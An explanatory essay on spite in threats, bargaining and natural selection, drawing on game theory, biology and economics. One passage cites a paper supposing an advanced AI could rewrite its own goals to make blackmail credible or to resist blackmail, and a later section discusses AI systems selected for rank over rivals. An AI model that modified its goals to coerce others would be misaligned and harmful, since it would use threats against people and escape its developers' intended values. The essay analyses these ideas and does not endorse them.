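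Across 101 test scenarios, two of Oesterheld and colleagues' methods made models respond to the substitute threats much as they did to the original ones. One method trained the model further on examples, and the other had it translate each substitute threat into an ordinary one before answering. But the researchers assume that Alice cares about the harm only as leverage. A sadistic Alice gets nothing from burning her own money, so she will keep threatening Bob with the advertisements. A spiteful Alice whose ill will is aimed at the agent itself might accept the substitute, since the agent does want her not to burn the money.

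### Refusing to pay, and paying people who pretend

Many people feel that one should never give in to threats, and Baumann offers a good reason. Paying encourages others to make threats, so giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than that. If a selfish extortionist knows that her target will never pay, she gains nothing by threatening him. Baumann cites the public American policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists.

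A policy of refusing to pay deters people who use harm as leverage, but not someone who wants the harm for its own sake. To the sadist in the table with α = 0.5, hurting the victim is worth $40 whether or not anybody pays. Refusing to pay her removes the only offer that would have stopped her, so the victim loses $100 to save $26.70. The policy may still do some good by making rich victims no more attractive than poor ones.

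Raising the cost of the harm can deter both kinds of threatener, but a sadist requires a larger increase. In the table's example, k would have to rise from $10 to more than $50. Retaliation that also hurts the victim is even less effective against a sadist. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost to him of $1,000. If he is certain to use it, a selfish Alice would lose $2,500 instead of $500 by carrying out her threat, which is too much to risk for the $1,000 she is demanding. For an Alice with α = 0.5, Bob's extra loss is worth $500, which offsets a quarter of the punishment. Even after his retaliation, pressing her button is still worth $3,000 to her.

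*Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011) tested how people behave when punishing brings no financial gain. In each of 15 rounds, one player demanded a tribute and could punish the other for refusing. The first players punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the second players paid. Players who cared only about money would never have punished or paid. Hardly any second players refused every demand, which suggests that a policy of never yielding is difficult to keep.

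Bolle and colleagues found the results compatible with linear spite, meaning a fixed weight like α. The punishers might instead have been trying to teach the others to pay. If so, it worked poorly, since the players they punished ignored the punishment or reacted badly. But people can persist with a threat that isn't working, so the experiment does not show that the punishers enjoyed the harm.

Another problem for a victim who pays is that selfish people can pretend to be cruel. If he cannot tell them from real sadists, paying costs him $26.70 each time, while refusing costs him an average of $100 multiplied by the chance that the threatener is a sadist. Paying is therefore better when that chance is above 26.7%. If 14 people made the same demand and only four were sadists, he would still do slightly better by paying them all. If more pretenders joined in, he would do better to refuse everyone,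 and the four sadists would carry out their threats. A pretender might also harm one victim to convince the next, so the payments could lead someone who does not enjoy cruelty to commit it.

An agent that could rewrite its own preferences could make credible threats without bluffing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that an advanced AI system might publicly change its goals to make its blackmail credible. It might also make itself a poor target for blackmail by adopting goals under which giving in would be very bad. These strategies are dangerous when opposing agents both use them. In the paper's simpler example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything under $80 unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing.

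### Threats between value systems

If groups with different values can trade in the future, they can also threaten each other. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay on moral trade, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

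The Forethought essay argues that even a few executed threats could cancel the gains from trade, because on many moral views bad things weigh more than good ones. A footnote supposes that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If the worst bads weigh the same as the best goods, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If they weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Threats could also do damage without anyone carrying them out. People with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing.

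The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is an illustration rather than an estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they "have not particularly dug into this issue". They add that little has been written publicly about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

Alice is indifferent to the animals, so she needs a way to make her threat believable. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, which summarizes the argument, mentions that groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments for this purpose. If Alice enjoyed cruelty, she would need neither, and the payment needed to stop her could be very large. Suppose she controls 1% of all resources and could use it to cause suffering that everyone else considers as bad as losing 100%. With α = 0.5, the smallest payment that would stop her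 is (50 − 1)/1.5, or nearly a third of all resources. This assumes she values the suffering on the same scale as her victims do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. Others could then trust a sadist to keep her promise, but an Alice who is indifferent to animal suffering could also bind herself to a threat she would otherwise abandon. A law might forbid such commitments, though MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a reliable system for preventing threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Even a perfect ban on threats would stop only the indifferent Alice, who has no reason to mistreat animals if she cannot bargain with their suffering. The sadist would still want to mistreat them, so the law would have to forbid the cruelty itself to stop her.

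## When natural selection favours harming rivals

The spite weights in models of war and extortion are assumptions, and natural selection is one possible source of the spite they represent. A gene for harming others can spread when the harm makes room for the actor's relatives, or when there are so few competitors that damaging one noticeably improves the actor's own position. Without such an advantage, an animal that harms itself to harm another should leave fewer offspring than one that does neither.

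### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for costly helping can spread. His condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

Rb − c > 0

where c is what the act costs the actor, b is what it brings the recipient, and R is the relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are numbers of offspring that reach adulthood. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring so that a full sibling (R = 0.5) can raise three more will spread, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

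If the act harms the recipient, b is negative, and the rule can hold only if R is negative too. R can be negative because it is a comparison rather than a measure of shared ancestry. It is positive for individuals who are more likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's gene, and negative for those who are less likely. Biologists call an act spite when it reduces the actor's own fitness and harms a negatively related individual, even in organisms that have no motives.

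Hamilton explained such harm by its effect on the victims, who mostly lack the gene for it. In 1975 E. O. Wilson explained it by its effect on the actor's relatives, who gain from the victims' absence. Some biologists have treated "Hamiltonian" and "Wilsonian" spite as separate processes, but Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter argue in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that they are two descriptions of the same process.

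Their argument starts from a population of constant size. If there is only room for a fixed number of adults, every place that one family loses goes to another, so the gains and losses from any act add up to zero. Suppose that an act costs the actor one surviving offspring and costs strangers three. The actor's relatives must then gain four. Suppose also that a relative carries the actor's gene with probability 0.5 and a stranger never does. Measured against strangers, relatives have R = 0.5. Measured against relatives, strangers have R = (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. The rule can now use either group:

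Wilson: 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1

Hamilton: (−1) × (−3) − 1 = 2

The totals differ because the two versions use different scales, but they always have the same sign. If the strangers lost only one offspring, the relatives would gain two, and both totals would be zero.

Harming strangers can have the same result as helping relatives. In an illustration by Lehmann and colleagues, two grey and two white adults have two young each, but there is room for only four of the young. If a grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both of a white adult's, three of the remaining five, or 60%, are grey. If it instead gives up one so that the other grey adult can have five rather than two, six out of ten are grey, which is also 60%. This equivalence depends on the shortage of places. If there were room for all the young, the harm would leave the grey family with three descendants instead of four, and it would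 fall behind families elsewhere that had harmed nobody.

Whether harming rivals spreads also depends on group size and migration. In another of their models, young animals harm immigrants from other groups at some loss to themselves. Suppose that each group has five adults and that a young animal loses 0.15 units for every unit of harm it inflicts. Their formulas then imply that the behaviour spreads only if fewer than about 35% of the young migrate. Below about 19%, the behaviour is selfish, because a parent whose young harm immigrants ends up with more surviving offspring. Between about 19% and 35%, the parent has fewer but related neighbours gain, which makes the behaviour spiteful. In groups of 50, with the same ratio of loss to harm, it spreads only if migration is below about 6%.

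### Bacteria that burst to poison strangers

Some bacteria kill competitors with toxins called bacteriocins. A strain that makes one also carries a gene for immunity to it, so the toxin mainly kills unrelated cells. Many producers release the toxin by bursting, which kills them. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* presents this as spite in Hamilton's sense, because both the producer and its victims lose, while the producer's relatives get the resources the victims would have used.

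This suicide is easiest to explain if only a few cells in a colony do it. Nobody knew how many did, because a cell that bursts itself looks much like one that a competitor has poisoned. Granato and Foster (2020), in *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, used two fluorescent colours to tell the two apart in *E. coli*. When they added a DNA-damaging toxin from another strain, about 85% of the cells burst and released toxins of their own.

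Theory predicts that bacteria should produce the most toxin when relatedness is intermediate, because there are then enough strangers nearby to kill and enough relatives to benefit. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, describes two experimental tests with parasites. In both, fewer hosts died when they carried a mixture of toxin-producing strains than when they carried a single strain, as one would expect if the strains were killing each other.

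Whether the bursting counts as spite depends on whether the actor is the cell or its lineage. The cell dies but its lineage gains, so Lehmann and colleagues classify such harm as selfish when they treat the whole lineage as the actor. A less secure example, though biologists often cite it, is the soldier larvae of some parasitic wasps, which kill other larvae inside the same caterpillar. In one species, female soldiers kill most of their brothers, and *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* calculates that the killing benefits even the victims' genes, because it helps their surviving siblings to reproduce.

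### When competitors are few

Selection can favour harm even when individuals cannot recognise relatives. In the 1970s some biologists suggested that animals hold larger territories than they need in order to keep others from breeding. Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, showed that this could be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everybody does it, a rare mutant that behaves differently does worse, but that the effect would be small in a large population. In their model, a bigger territory lowers its holder's fertility. Patel, West and Biernaskie reanalyse a simple version in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. Their solution implies that each holder in a population of N gives up 1/N of its potential offspring to keep others out, which is a tenth in a population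 of ten but only a thousandth in a population of a thousand.

The general theory comes from Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. Suppose that everyone in a population of N behaves alike except for one mutant. The mutant's type spreads if it does better than the average of the other N − 1, so selection favours whatever maximises

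m₁ − (m₂ + m₃ + … + m_N)/(N − 1)

This is the mutant's relative payoff, its own material payoff minus the average of its rivals'. It is also the spite formula with a weight of 1/(N − 1) on each rival. A mutant can therefore spread by raising its own payoff or by lowering its rivals'.

With two competitors the weight is 1, which rules out any deal that benefits both. The table shows how quickly the weight falls as the number of competitors grows. The last column gives the share of the bargaining range that survives, which is (N − 2)/N. It comes from applying the earlier formula to two members of the population who both have this weight and whose costs of war are fixed.

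| Competitors | Spite weight on each rival | Share of the bargaining range that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 98% |

Biologists disagree about whether to call this spite. Hamilton noticed that if relatedness is measured against the whole population of N individuals, including the actor, then everybody else has a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) to the actor. Indiscriminate harm then seems to satisfy his rule for spite. Patel and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out a benefit to the actor. Harming a rival reduces competition for everyone who remains, and in a small population the actor's own offspring get much of that benefit. They conclude that indiscriminate harm evolves only when the actor gains, which makes it selfish, and that true spite requires aiming the harm at non-relatives. Male fig wasps,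 which fight over females inside a single fig, seem to fit this account, since they fight much more intensely when there are fewer males in the fig.

Their argument about fitness is convincing, but it doesn't show what the animal wants. Eating evolved because it raises fitness, yet animals want food for its own sake. Similarly, selection for an advantage over rivals could produce an intrinsic wish to see them lose, which is the kind of spite that matters for bargaining. It could equally produce a fixed habit of fighting without that wish.

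### Two firms and a price war

Relative payoffs matter in markets too. Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If its rival produces q, a selfish firm does best by producing (12 − q)/2, so two selfish firms produce 4 each. The price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose that each firm wants to maximise its lead over the other. The first firm's lead is

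(q₁ − q₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂)

which is largest at q₁ = 6, whatever the rival does. Both firms produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The second row shows how the price war starts. A firm that raises its output from 4 to 6 reduces its own profit by 4 and its rival's by 8. If the rival then copies the more profitable firm, both end up at 6. The last row shows why they stay there. A firm that cuts its output to 5 makes some money but less than its rival, so an observer looking for a successful firm to imitate would pick the rival.

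Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, on the grounds that those that don't will fail, a conjecture associated with Milton Friedman. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this need not hold when firms have market power, meaning that their own output affects the price. A firm can give up some profit, hurt its profit-maximising competitors more than it hurts itself, and outlast them.

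Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) write in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, in any symmetric two-player game, Schaffer's stable strategy is what two players would choose if each cared only about relative payoff. Players who imitate whoever is doing best and occasionally experiment often end up at the same strategy. Some games have no such strategy because, as in rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to some other choice.

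The firms together lose 32 in the price war, but their customers' surplus, the value they get from the product beyond what they pay, rises from 32 to 72. Society as a whole is better off by 8. A war between two armies has no customers who gain, so the market result shows that selection can produce self-defeating rivalry, but not that this rivalry is bad for everyone else.

Adding more firms narrows the difference between selfish firms and firms that care about relative payoff, because competition among selfish firms also brings the price down. With N firms in this market, selfish ones would charge 12/(N + 1), or about 1.09 when there are ten. Firms that care about relative payoff still drive the price to zero, however many there are. Each places a weight of only 1/(N − 1) on any one rival, but a lower price hurts all N − 1 of them, and the weights add up to 1. But an attack on a single rival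 harms only that rival, so its value to the attacker falls as the number of competitors grows.

### War among a small number of states

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's idea to the choice between war and a peaceful division. In their model, n players form random pairs, and each pair can either accept a given split of a prize or fight over it. In a fight, each side chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning depends on its spending and its strength. Neither side recovers what it spends.

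Two selfish players of equal strength would each spend a quarter of the prize on a war. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.25 to each, so either would accept any share of at least a quarter. When selection acts on relative payoff among n players, the smallest acceptable share is n/(4(n − 1)), which is a third with four players and a half with two. With only two players, each also spends half the prize on a war, so together they use up all of it. If a player refuses 49% and fights, both players therefore end up with nothing on average, whereas the opponent would otherwise have had 51%.

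When one side is stronger, the acceptable terms shift in its favour. Suppose there are four players and one member of a pair has a two-thirds chance of winning. If selfish, that side would accept as little as 44% of the prize. Selection on relative payoff raises its minimum to 52%, so it would refuse an even split. A deal is still possible because the weaker side will settle for 19%. The two sides always have more than one acceptable division unless they are the only players, in which case the only acceptable division gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

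As n grows, these minimum shares approach the selfish ones, because a fight lowers the payoffs of the two who fight and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If two states in a system of ten ruin each other, the relative position of the other eight improves.

### Can spite make people fairer?

Small populations can also change how players behave in the ultimatum game. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, simulated a version in which a proposer either splits the money equally or keeps 90%. Responders either accept every offer or reject unfair ones. Each player takes both roles at different times, so there are four possible types of player. A spiteful player makes unfair offers but rejects unfair offers from others.

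When players met at random, about 71% of 10,000 simulated populations ended up with everyone making unfair offers and accepting them. In the rest, everyone made fair offers. Forber and Smead then added negative assortment, where players meet types unlike their own more often than by chance. A responder who rejects an unfair offer loses 0.1 while the proposer loses 0.9, so rejection can give the responder a relative advantage once negative assortment is above 1/9. When a fair offer is rejected, both players lose 0.5 and neither gains a relative advantage, so making fair offers protects proposers from spiteful responders.

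At an assortment of 0.15, no population settled into universal unfairness, and the average proportion of fair offers rose from 28.5% to 60.6%. Most populations became a mixture of spiteful players and fair players who would accept any offer. Raising assortment further reduced fair offers, to 43.7% at 0.30, because spiteful players became more numerous.

The gain in fairness also brings waste, which these percentages don't measure. By Forber and Smead's formula, about 54% of a mixed population is spiteful when assortment is 0.15. Whenever two spiteful players meet, each rejects the other's offer, so roughly a quarter of encounters produce nothing for anybody. If everyone made and accepted unfair offers, no money would be wasted. Forber and Smead also doubt that the rejections in these mixed populations are punishment, because unfair offers are common there and a responder who rejects one is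 not defending a norm.

One suggestion is that the small groups of early humans may have supplied some of the assortment. But a population of N produces an assortment of only 1/(N − 1), so going above 1/9 requires fewer than ten people. A band of 30 would produce about 0.03, and even 0.05 made almost no difference in the simulations. The rest would have to come from something else, such as frequent dealings with outsiders who behave differently.

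The same two philosophers also found that making cooperation more valuable can help spite to invade. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* sets out their model. Cooperators give each partner they meet a payoff of b, where b is more than the baseline of 1. Spiteful individuals pay a cost a to withhold this benefit, so their partners get only 1. Every individual meets all the others equally often. Selection favours spite when

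b > a(N − 1) + 1

With a = 0.1, the benefit has to exceed 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100. Rearranging the condition gives (b − 1)/(N − 1) > a, which contains Schaffer's weight, 1/(N − 1), again. Withholding the benefit does a harm of b − 1, which grows with the benefit, and each unit of harm is worth 1/(N − 1) to the individual who inflicts it.

Spite can also take over through random drift. As b grows, both types gain so much from cooperators that the fitness lost through spite becomes a small proportion of the total, so selection against it is weak. When the two philosophers removed the advantage of small numbers from their simulations, spite still became more common as b rose, and its chance of taking over approached 50%.

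*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* tries to solve this by adding an extra cost when two spiteful individuals meet, such as the cost of a fight. This limits how far spite can spread. With 100 individuals, a = 0.1, b = 26 and an extra cost of 1, selection favours spite only until there are about 16 spiteful individuals. But the first spiteful mutant has no other spiteful individuals to meet, so the extra cost does nothing to keep it out.

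### Hostility between groups

People are often spiteful towards other groups while treating their own well. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, ask whether selection on relative payoff could produce this combination. In their model, two groups of n people fight over a prize. Each person decides how much effort to contribute, and everyone in the winning group benefits equally, so each is tempted to let others do the fighting. A type is stable if no mutant would do better than the average of everyone else in both groups.

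Each person puts a weight a on the payoffs of comrades and a spite weight s on those of enemies. The stable combinations satisfy

a = 1/((2n − 1)(n − 1)) − ns/(n − 1)

For groups of two, this is a = 1/3 − 2s. A person who gives a comrade's payoff a weight of 1/3 and has no spite towards the enemy fights as hard as one who is indifferent to the comrade and has a spite weight of 1/6. In this model, love of one's own side and hatred of the other are substitutes, because selection acts on how hard people fight and not on their motive.

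People who feel ill will towards their comrades can also satisfy the formula, but Konrad and Morath exclude them by assumption. With groups of two, for example, someone who puts a spite weight of a third on each of the other three people, comrade included, satisfies it. Such a person cares about relative payoff. So the model shows that selection is compatible with loyalty to one's group, but it does not explain why people would be loyal rather than mildly hostile to everybody.

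The spite weights are also tiny unless the groups are very small. The largest stable weight without ill will towards comrades is 1/45 in groups of five and 1/4,950 in groups of 50. Real hostility between ethnic groups or nations must have another source or have evolved under different conditions.

One proposal is that war between groups favoured hostility towards outsiders. In a 2007 simulation of early human groups by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, people could inherit altruism towards their own group, hostility towards outsiders, both or neither. Altruists did worse than selfish members of the same group, and hostile people missed the benefits of peaceful exchange. But groups with many hostile altruists tended to win wars and take over the losers' territory. In the simulation, the two traits could spread only together.

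In Choi and Bowles's model, love of one's own group and hatred of outsiders reinforce each other, whereas in Konrad and Morath's they are substitutes, because selection rewards different things in the two models. Choi and Bowles's model requires victorious groups to replace defeated ones often enough to outweigh the losses that altruists suffer within their groups, and researchers still dispute how common and how deadly prehistoric wars were. Konrad and Morath's result does not require this and would hold even if everyone changed groups at random after each conflict. It also does not depend on frightening anyone, because nobody in their model can observe anyone else's preferences.

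### States, firms and AI systems

Selection on rank could in principle push spite weights towards 1 when there are only two competitors, such as two superpowers, two dominant firms or two leading AI systems. But this also requires that selection happens repeatedly, that a competitor's rank decides whether its type continues, and that the prize is roughly fixed.

Natural selection is a poor fit for states because they rarely die and do not reproduce. Konrad and Morath suggest that governments may instead imitate other governments that have done well. The price war shows that imitation can have the same effect as reproduction, but this depends on how the imitator judges success. A firm that compares itself with its own past will notice that cutting output from 6 to 5 raised its profit from 0 to 5, and it will probably keep the change even though its rival earns 6. Citizens often judge governments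 in a similar way, by whether life has improved. Also, copying a rival's weapons programme does not make a government want the rival to suffer.

Natural selection favours harming rivals only when the prize is fixed. In some species of ants, workers kill male larvae, which are less closely related to them than female larvae are. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the workers benefit only if food limits the colony. If the limit is the number of eggs the queen lays, killing a brother doesn't make room for a sister. Disputed territory and customers in a saturated market are limited like the food, but in a growing economy a competitor can expand without displacing anyone. While the two firms in the price war earn nothing, a selfish pair in another market earn 16 each and can invest it.

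Most real competition lies in between. If success depends on a firm's own profit minus half its rival's, each of the two firms produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, so they lose a bit more than a quarter of their selfish profit instead of all of it. Firms may also need a minimum profit to stay in business. If each needed a profit of 5 to pay its rent, a price war would bankrupt both, and neither firm's way of competing would be copied.

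AI systems could meet the conditions more easily than states do, because developers can copy and replace them quickly and the supply of computing power may be nearly fixed in the short run. Much depends on how developers choose which systems to keep. If they keep the ones that earn the most or serve users best, they select mainly for absolute performance, but training that repeatedly keeps the winners of contests between systems selects for rank.

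Agents that choose their own goals, or those of their successors, have another way to avoid this outcome. A government or an AI system that understands why rank matters can pursue it as a means to survival without coming to value a rival's losses. It would then have good reason to sign an enforceable agreement that ended the contest. The two firms, for example, could agree to produce 3 each and earn 18 each. Firms that care about profit would welcome this, but firms that care only about relative payoff would see no improvement, because they are tied both in the price war and under the agreement. If nobody enforced the agreement, such a firm would go back to producing 6, which would leave its own profit at 18 but reduce its rival's from 18 to 9.

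## When being known as spiteful pays

The price war between the two firms came from selection on rank, which is weak in a large population. Spite can also spread in a large population where selection rewards agents only for what they earn, if the people they deal with can see the spite and give way to it. This rests on Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that someone visibly committed to a course of action can gain from the commitment, because others have to adjust.

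Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach. In their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) credit a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari with the version that most later work follows. Agents meet in pairs, and each does whatever best serves its own preferences, given what the other is doing. Selection then depends only on their material payoffs, not on how satisfied they are. Preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common because successful people have more children or others copy them. Spiteful preferences therefore spread only if they raise the spiteful agent's own material payoff, however much that agent enjoys a rival's losses.

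A reputation for spite can benefit an agent because the other side may behave differently when it expects spite. If the other side's behaviour were fixed, a selfish agent would always pick the action that gained it the most, and an agent with any other preference would sometimes gain less.

### A visibly spiteful firm

In the market with price 12 − Q and no costs, two selfish firms produce 4 each and earn 16 each. Suppose that firm 1 has a spite weight of 0.5 and that firm 2 is selfish and knows this. Firm 1 now maximises its own profit minus half of firm 2's, which gives the best responses

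q₁ = 6 − q₂/4 and q₂ = 6 − q₁/2

Both hold when firm 1 produces about 5.1 and firm 2 about 3.4. Firm 1's profit rises from 16 to 17.6, and firm 2's falls to 11.8.

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 reduces its output. If firm 2 had kept its output at 4, firm 1's extra output would have lowered firm 1's profit to 14.7. Firm 2's reduction raises the price again, which adds 2.9 to firm 1's profit.

With less spite, the trade is even better. At a weight of 0.1, overproducing costs firm 1 less than 0.07 and gains it 0.55 through firm 2's response. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game with finely adjustable actions, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits the agent who has it, as long as others can see it. That amount may be negative, such as kindness in place of spite. The reason is that a selfish agent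 is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a small bias barely lowers its payoff directly, but the effect of the other side's reaction need not be that small.

| Firm 1's spite weight | Firm 2's spite weight | Outputs | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.1 and 3.4 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
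| 1 | 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Against a selfish rival, the most profitable weight is 1. But as spite spreads, spiteful firms meet each other more often, and two firms with weights of 0.5 earn only 11.5 each. A selfish firm facing one of them would earn slightly more, 11.8, so selection will not push everyone to 0.5. The weight that no newcomer can beat is 1/3. A firm with that weight earns more than a selfish firm would, both against a selfish rival (17.3 rather than 16) and against a rival with a weight of 1/3 (13.5 rather than 13.0). The choice between a selfish character and a spiteful one is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm earns 13.5 when all have a weight of 1/3 and 16 when all are selfish.

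### Substitutes and complements

Firm 2 produces less because the two outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one side does more, the other does best by doing less. If the other does best by doing more too, their actions are strategic complements, and visible spite backfires.

If two firms sell products that people use together, such as printers and ink, each firm's price might be 12 minus its own output plus half the other's. Selfish firms produce 8 each and earn 64. If one firm has a visible spite weight of 0.5, it reduces its output to hurt its partner, and the partner cuts back as well. The spiteful firm then earns about 62 and its partner about 60. Here selection favours an altruistic weight of 1/3, and when both firms have that weight, each earns 67.5.

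Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, were the first to show that the result depends on this distinction. Their model allowed agents to be selfish or kind but not spiteful, so for substitutes they found selfishness to be stable. As Alger and Weibull recount, Bolle and Possajennikov pointed out in 2000 that selfishness is stable there only because the model excludes spite. If a firm's price falls by 1 for each unit it produces and by b for each unit the other firm produces, the stable spite weight is b/(2 + b). That gives 1/3 for the original duopoly, where b = 1, and −1/3 for printers and ink, where b = −0.5.

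A population may never reach a weight, even if that weight is stable. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion paper by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, proves that the population will reach the stable weight from any starting mixture of weights between −1 and 1 when b is between −0.5 and 0.4. For two firms selling identical products, b is outside that range.

Whether it pays to be known as spiteful or as kind does not depend on whether the actions themselves help or harm the other side. Cleaning a shared kitchen helps a housemate, but if the kitchen only needs cleaning once, the two people's efforts are substitutes. Someone who visibly enjoys leaving the other in a mess will clean less, and the other will clean more. Weapons harm the other side, but where one side's weapons give the other more reason to arm, a reputation for hatred leads the enemy to build a larger army. In Klumpp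 and Mialon's contests, where only the weaker side backs off, visible hatred helps the stronger side and hurts the weaker one.

Alger and Weibull suggest that this could have made some human populations kinder than others. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so the hunters' efforts are complements. Gathering roots and berries is closer to neutral, but when food is scarce, each person's gathering leaves less for the rest, so their efforts are substitutes. Alger and Weibull offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

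### Toughness in bargaining

In a negotiation, the more one side insists on, the more the other often has to concede to get a deal. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, start from evidence that people become tougher when they have to take a stand against somebody. Owners, for example, ask more for an object than they would have paid for it. In their model, opponents can observe how tough a bargainer is and adjust, and selection favours whoever does better materially. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

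Spite can make a side a tougher bargainer and win it a larger share, as the even contest from the earlier model of war shows. Suppose that the two sides always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. If both are selfish, each gets 0.5 of the prize. If side 1 has a visible spite weight of 1, the least it will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and it gets 0.55. Everyone therefore gains by being slightly more spiteful than their opponents, as long as a deal is still possible. The only weight that no newcomer with a different weight can beat is exactly 1. When both sides have this weight, each gets 0.5, as if they were selfish, but the range has shrunk to a single point, so the smallest misjudgement leads to war.

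Real opponents do misjudge each other, so we might expect selection to stop short of that point. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) adds evolving preferences to a standard bargaining model of conflict and finds that irrational toughness wins better bargains but also causes more wasteful conflict. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), tough behaviour survives in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, and almost all of the surplus may be lost.

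A simpler game that Alger and Weibull discuss shows how that can happen. Two players each decide whether to press or yield. If both yield, they get 2 each. If only one presses, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both press, each loses 1. Selfish players press two-thirds of the time and average 0.67. A player with a spite weight above 0.2 presses whatever the other does. Selfish opponents who can see this will yield, so the first of these bullies get 4 almost every time. Bullies multiply until they make up 10 in 13 of the population. By then they mostly meet each other, and both types average 0.15.

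The bully's advantage comes from being certain to press, but pride or a false belief in one's own strength would also make someone certain to press. In Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's market, selection also favours firms that overestimate demand. Owners who are not spiteful can get the same effect by hiring a manager on a contract that rewards sales as well as profit. So these models explain why visible aggressiveness might spread, but not why it would take the form of spite.

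### When nobody can see the spite

The main objection comes from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of a game with a finite number of actions and asked which populations would be stable. If agents meet at random in a very large population and cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable population has to behave as selfish agents would in equilibrium. Alger and Weibull reach a similar conclusion for games with a continuous range of actions.

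The duopoly shows why. If firm 2 takes firm 1 for an ordinary selfish firm, it keeps producing 4. Firm 1, with its hidden weight of 0.5, produces 5 and earns 15, so it has paid 1 for its spite and got nothing back. (Firm 2 earns only 12, so selection on rank in a population of two would still favour the spiteful firm. Hidden spite needs few competitors, while visible spite needs a responsive one.)

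In the ultimatum game, too, a responder who is sure to reject low offers gains only if the proposer knows it beforehand. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* finds that selection wipes out tough responders unless proposers directly observe their commitment. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, find that fair-mindedness has the same weakness. Their players bid in turn for shares of a pie of unknown size, and neither gets anything if the bids add up to more than the pie. Two selfish players bid a half and a quarter, and reach agreement only a quarter of the time. Players who dislike unequal shares do better than selfish ones against either type if everybody knows each player's type. When players know only how common each type is, selfish players take over in most simulations.

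Most real cases lie between full visibility and none, where mild spite can still pay even when strong spite does not. Suppose that firms in the duopoly can see each other's preferences in some fraction of their encounters and otherwise assume their rival is typical of the population. Among selfish rivals, a weight of 0.5 pays only if it is visible more than 38% of the time, but a weight of 0.1 pays from about 8%. The stable weight is 0.33 with full visibility, 0.21 when preferences are visible in half of encounters and 0.06 when they are visible in a tenth. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* proves the equivalent result for overconfident firms, whose surviving bias shrinks as visibility falls but disappears only when visibility is zero.

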